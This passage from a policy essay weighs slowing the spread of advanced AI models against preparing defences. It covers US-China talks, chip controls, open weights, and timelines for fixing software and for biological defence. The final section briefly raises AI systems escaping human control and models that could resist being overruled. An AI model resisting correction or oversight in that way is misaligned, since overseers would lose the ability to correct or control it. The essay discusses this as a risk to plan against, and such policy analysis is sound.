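Only the Chinese government can impose rules on most of those developers, so its talks with the US government matter more than their results so far suggest. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which agree on the substance but use different names for the technology; the American one calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

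The US-China dialogue on AI had begun by 11 November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. It quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Their incident alert channel was still in development a day later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

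That isn't slow by historical standards. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow on 20 June 1963, and the line opened 71 days later. At the same speed, a US–China channel would have opened around 5 December.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.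 The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The two governments are therefore talking often enough to react within a typical response window, but they have agreed to something much narrower than oversight. Exchanging testing methods could eventually lead Chinese developers to test open models before publishing them, but nothing announced so far requires it. China's existing AI rules also focus more on political content and social stability than on hacking or biological weapons, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, as cited by The Next Web.

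An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. It suits an accident like the one at OpenAI, where one company knows what its agents did and can tell its government. It is less suited to an attack with a downloaded model. If someone in a third country ran GLM-5.3 on rented American servers, the Chinese developer wouldn't know, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would clearly be responsible for warning the other.

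## Should governments slow the spread or prepare for it?

Governments should mainly prepare, and use short delays to give the preparations time to work. The available delays mostly last between two weeks and a few months, which is long enough to fix a web browser but not to refit a country's power stations. Biological defences take even longer, so governments need to start on them before a dangerous model exists. The case for withholding a model's weights is also strongest in biology.

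### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue for restricting access to AI capabilities. In their view, large states can deter one another because they can threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists are harder to deter, so governments have to limit terrorists' capabilities, as they already do by guarding enriched uranium. Even rival states may cooperate on this, as when the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

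Hendrycks and colleagues propose combining chip controls, protection of model weights and safeguards on the models. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and record every resale. Inspectors would compare the records with the chips in each data centre, and the chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them without permission. Companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but the plan doesn't require them to keep out a rival superpower's spies, since that could take years and American developers could lose many of their foreign researchers. Developers would also filter requests and check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user couldn't.

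They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. The plan needs something like this, because filters and identity checks don't apply to a downloaded copy.

Toner's objection that controls on a fixed capability grow more intrusive over time applies most clearly to chip tracking. Hendrycks and colleagues support chip tracking by citing a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. But the compute needed for a given level of performance falls severalfold each year, so inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips to stop the same capability from spreading.

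In the April 2025 version of their paper, they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say that it gives policymakers time to strengthen society's defences. That is close to Toner's own view, although she takes them to want to prevent the spread indefinitely. When she presses other supporters of strict controls, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two while defenders prepare. She can accept such short delays, but not the permanent surveillance that a lasting ban would require.

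### Resilience without emergency powers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against "extraordinary" government action on AI. They mean action that restricts people before any harm has occurred, puts the burden on toolmakers rather than criminals, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the more justification they think it needs.

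They accept chip export controls as a modest step, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. But they worry that if open models are only months behind, a government determined to stop the spread would have to license developers, restrict open weights and perhaps limit access to hosted models too. It might then do the same for the next technology that criminals could misuse.

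They also point to technologies that governments failed to contain, or didn't try to. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Another example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs into software until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could. Defenders got more out of them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

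In June 2026, the American government imposed restrictions on AI models quickly and without much preparation. On 12 June, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The White House put Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so hard to comply with that it withdrew both products for everyone, including customers who used them for defence. The government also blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

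*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) predicts more episodes like this if officials have no other tools ready. It recommends that CAISI hire more staff and develop tests for open-weight models now, so that officials have options other than a ban when a worrying model appears. Even people who favour restrictions have good reason to support this preparation, because a government has to be able to test a model to restrict it sensibly.

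The weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's plan is that it depends on work they admit the American government does badly. Congress would have to fund it, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of organisations would have to change how they work. Giving orders to a few AI companies is much easier than improving security at every hospital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

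They answer that access controls can fail all at once. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, a country that relied on the controls will have no other protection. That is a strong reason to prepare, but not a reason to reject controls that could delay the spread by a few months. *Beyond the Binary* likewise treats preparation as an addition to governing advanced models, not a replacement for it.

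### Giving defenders the same models

Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike, signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in July 2026. The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also say that relying on a few closed models is risky, because those models can fail or be misused in ways that outsiders can't detect.

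They had two good examples from the summer. Hugging Face had to rely on GLM-5.2 when it investigated the July attack. When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June, customers had no say, but no company could have taken away a model they had downloaded.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many of the other signatories publish these models or build products on them. Developers of closed models would gain from rules that made open release harder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

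Dario Amodei said he didn't want a ban on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the claim that open models necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In a statement published by Anthropic, he said testers should settle such questions before a model is released rather than assume the answer.

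The other difficulty is that some defenders adapt more slowly than attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, as The Next Web reports. Delangue's claim is plausible for a large company that protects millions of customers at once, but much less so for organisations that have to install and maintain each defence themselves.

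Tse and colleagues offer a framework for judging individual releases, in which openness reduces risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them. Whether a model is safe to release can therefore depend on how well prepared a society is. This is difficult to apply because a developer can't release weights only to well-prepared societies, but it gives governments that want the benefits of open models an extra reason to pay for defences.

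### From the spread of a capability to the harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors, gives the most useful account of what preparation involves. It describes a chain from the development of a capability to its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Governments and companies can act before each stage. The paper calls action on the first two stages "capability-modifying" and action on the other three "adaptation". It compares the distinction to climate policy, where cutting emissions deals with the cause and flood defences reduce the damage.

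Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message written to fool a particular person.

| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing messages | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals gain access to the model | Release it in stages, through a hosted service |
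| Use | A criminal writes to employees of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: hide staff contact details, punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for the message and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious messages, require a second person's approval to open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: plant false documents, discourage staff with the necessary know-how from working for that state |

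Adaptation takes the spread as given and tries to reduce its effects. A simple formula shows how the measures combine:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $200,000, causing $10 million in damage. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the damage falls to $1.25 million. It would then return to $10 million only if open release of the model led to eight times as many attempts. No single measure has to be very effective, although real savings would be smaller if criminals moved to less protected targets.

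The same arithmetic is less reassuring for a pandemic, where a single successful attempt could do unacceptable harm and remedies come slowly. Bernardi and his co-authors also don't claim that the measures they suggest would work. They treat putting them into practice as a separate problem, and note that governments took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### How much time each kind of delay buys

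The estimates below mostly come from single cases, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Measure | Extra time | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access to a hosted model | About two months before public access | Defenders outside the chosen group have to wait | Mythos Preview |
| Delayed open weights | Two weeks so far, perhaps up to three months | People who need open models have to wait | GLM-5.3 |
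| Stronger security | Up to the whole window, if it prevents a theft | Slower research and stricter hiring | The LLaMA leak of 2023 |
| Chip controls | About three months if they halve rivals' compute | Lost sales and friction with allies | The catch-up formula |
| Earlier forecasts and tests | Months, sometimes more than a year | False alarms | Warnings about biology and hacking |

Staged access has the best record, because Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to fix flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon support this kind of restriction but note that it delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They also warn against wasting the time it gains, drawing a comparison with China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus largely out for two years, but many elderly people were still unvaccinated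 when the controls ended, and a wave of deaths followed.

A developer that holds back its weights can gain time only until another developer publishes an equally good model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 82 days after Z.ai's announcement. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was at least as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have gained at most 82 days by waiting longer, unless Moonshot had waited too.

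The benefit of better security is harder to see because the thefts it prevents never happen. Suppose defenders would normally have six months to prepare, but there is a 10% chance that someone will steal a model's weights and publish them immediately, leaving no time. Cutting that chance to 2% adds only about two weeks on average. But it makes having no time to prepare much less likely, which matters more than the average if a single attack could do enormous damage.

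Earlier forecasts can add the most time, and they don't require anyone to withhold a model. By May 2024, almost two years before Mythos Preview, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were paying for work to protect important systems against AI that can find software flaws. ARPA-H is also spending more than $40 million on tools to find and fix flaws in hospital systems. These programmes show that officials can act on a forecast, but funding the development of tools doesn't get them installed in thousands of hospitals.

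Security agencies seem to be planning for hacking capabilities to spread. In June 2026, the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to act against AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking tools can be restricted to well-meaning users.

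### Six months to protect software

Six months is within AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking, and is a reasonable deadline for testing what defenders can finish. The table's software figures are invented examples, while the biological figures come from real dates.

| Defence | Time needed | Result with six months |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a browser that updates automatically | About 3 months | 3 months to spare |
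| Fix power-station equipment that gets updates once a year | Up to 14 months | Up to 8 months late |
| Begin a screening rule for synthetic DNA | 18 months | 12 months late |
| Vaccinate half of a large country's population against a new virus | 19 months | 13 months late |

A browser maker with early access to a new model can find flaws, fix them and send the fixes to users within the window. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think companies such as Mozilla may have needed only a few weeks with Mythos. The fixes reach users quickly because browsers update automatically.

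For other software, flaws may be easier to find than to fix. Aspen Digital concludes that Mythos and other new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Developers have to test each fix, and the organisations that install it have to test it again. Their caution is reasonable, since a faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and many other businesses around the world in 2024.

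For example, the supplier of equipment used by many power companies might take two months to produce a fix, which each company installs at its yearly maintenance shutdown. If the shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, only a third of the companies have the fix after six months. Delaying the open-weight model by another three months would raise the share to 58%. If the companies installed updates every three months, all of them would have the fix within five months, without delaying the model further.

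The quarterly schedule would also help against later models, whereas governments and developers would have to negotiate a new delay for each one. But a power company can't change its schedule quickly, because it may need spare equipment, more staff and permission from a regulator. Anthropic itself has said that securing critical infrastructure may take years, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, a report from the British think tank BISI. The work therefore has to begin well before anyone announces a dangerous model.

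Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that companies will do enough alone, since security firms have little reason to design products for small groups of poorly funded customers. They want governments to pay for defensive tools, test them on digital copies of real control systems and send engineers to help utilities and hospitals use them. In the meantime, remedies such as backup power can limit the damage from unfixed flaws.

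### Six months to prepare for a biological attack

Even a very fast vaccine programme takes much longer than six months. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Half the American population was fully vaccinated by August 2021, 19 months after the genome was published. That speed was possible because researchers had worked on related viruses for years and governments had spent billions of dollars on manufacturing. Amodei calls defence against engineered viruses "a multi-year operational task in the best case".

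Scientists can't finish a vaccine until they know which virus it must target, so preparation means more general work, such as building factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. Toner suggests stockpiles, disease monitoring, and research into vaccines that work against many strains, such as a universal flu vaccine. She says she isn't an expert and offers her list only as a sketch.

Screening DNA orders needs no new science, but the American government has still been slow to require it. Companies that make DNA to order check each sequence and customer so that they can refuse to help someone build a dangerous virus. The government issued voluntary guidance on this in 2010. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a stronger system that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened their orders. The requirement was due to begin in April 2025, 18 months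 after his order. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. The requirement would not have covered buyers without federal funding.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers also need time to get materials and equipment and to learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. These steps could make the time to respond longer than the lag between models, and each one gives the authorities a chance to stop an attack. But the lag itself offers no more protection than it does in hacking. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well.

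Three extra months make little difference when a defence takes 18 months to put in place, but an early warning can help much more. For example, a government that began an 18-month screening programme in February 2025, when OpenAI gave its warning about biology, would have finished in August 2026.

The slow pace of biological defence also strengthens the case against publishing the weights of expert-level virology models. A downloaded model can help a defender find and fix software flaws within weeks, but much of the time in biological defence goes to factories, trials and distribution, which open weights do little to speed up. Vaccine researchers could still use a hosted model after an identity check. Banning the release of these weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would therefore give up less defensive benefit than a similar ban for hacking models, and would prevent a release that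 nobody could reverse.

Such a ban would eventually stop working, because the cost of training an equivalent model would keep falling, and some specialised biological models were never expensive to train. It would also need China's agreement, since the best open-weight models come from there. A government that supported the ban should still fund defences in case it fails.

### When preparation may not be enough

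Toner admits that the adaptation buffer may be too short, even if governments use it well. She is most worried about several new threats arriving within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between states. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances".

Arithmetic supports her concern. If a new dangerous capability appears every six months and each defence takes 18 months, a government has to work on three defences at once. If one appears every three months, the government has to work on six. A government with only enough experts for three will then fall further behind with every new threat, even if it completes each project on time.

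Her argument also covers only misuse, not AI systems that escape human control. The most advanced model could pose that danger while only its developer has access to it, before the capability spreads. The delay before other developers catch up would then give defenders no time to prepare.

Bernardi and his co-authors apply adaptation to a slower kind of loss of control, in which companies and governments gradually hand important decisions to AI. They suggest limits on automation in high-stakes work, human oversight, and ways to remove an AI system that makes harmful decisions. These measures depend on people still being able to overrule the system. For a model that could resist being overruled, Toner sees more promise in measures aimed at the frontier, such as export controls and chip features that could help verify a US-China agreement.
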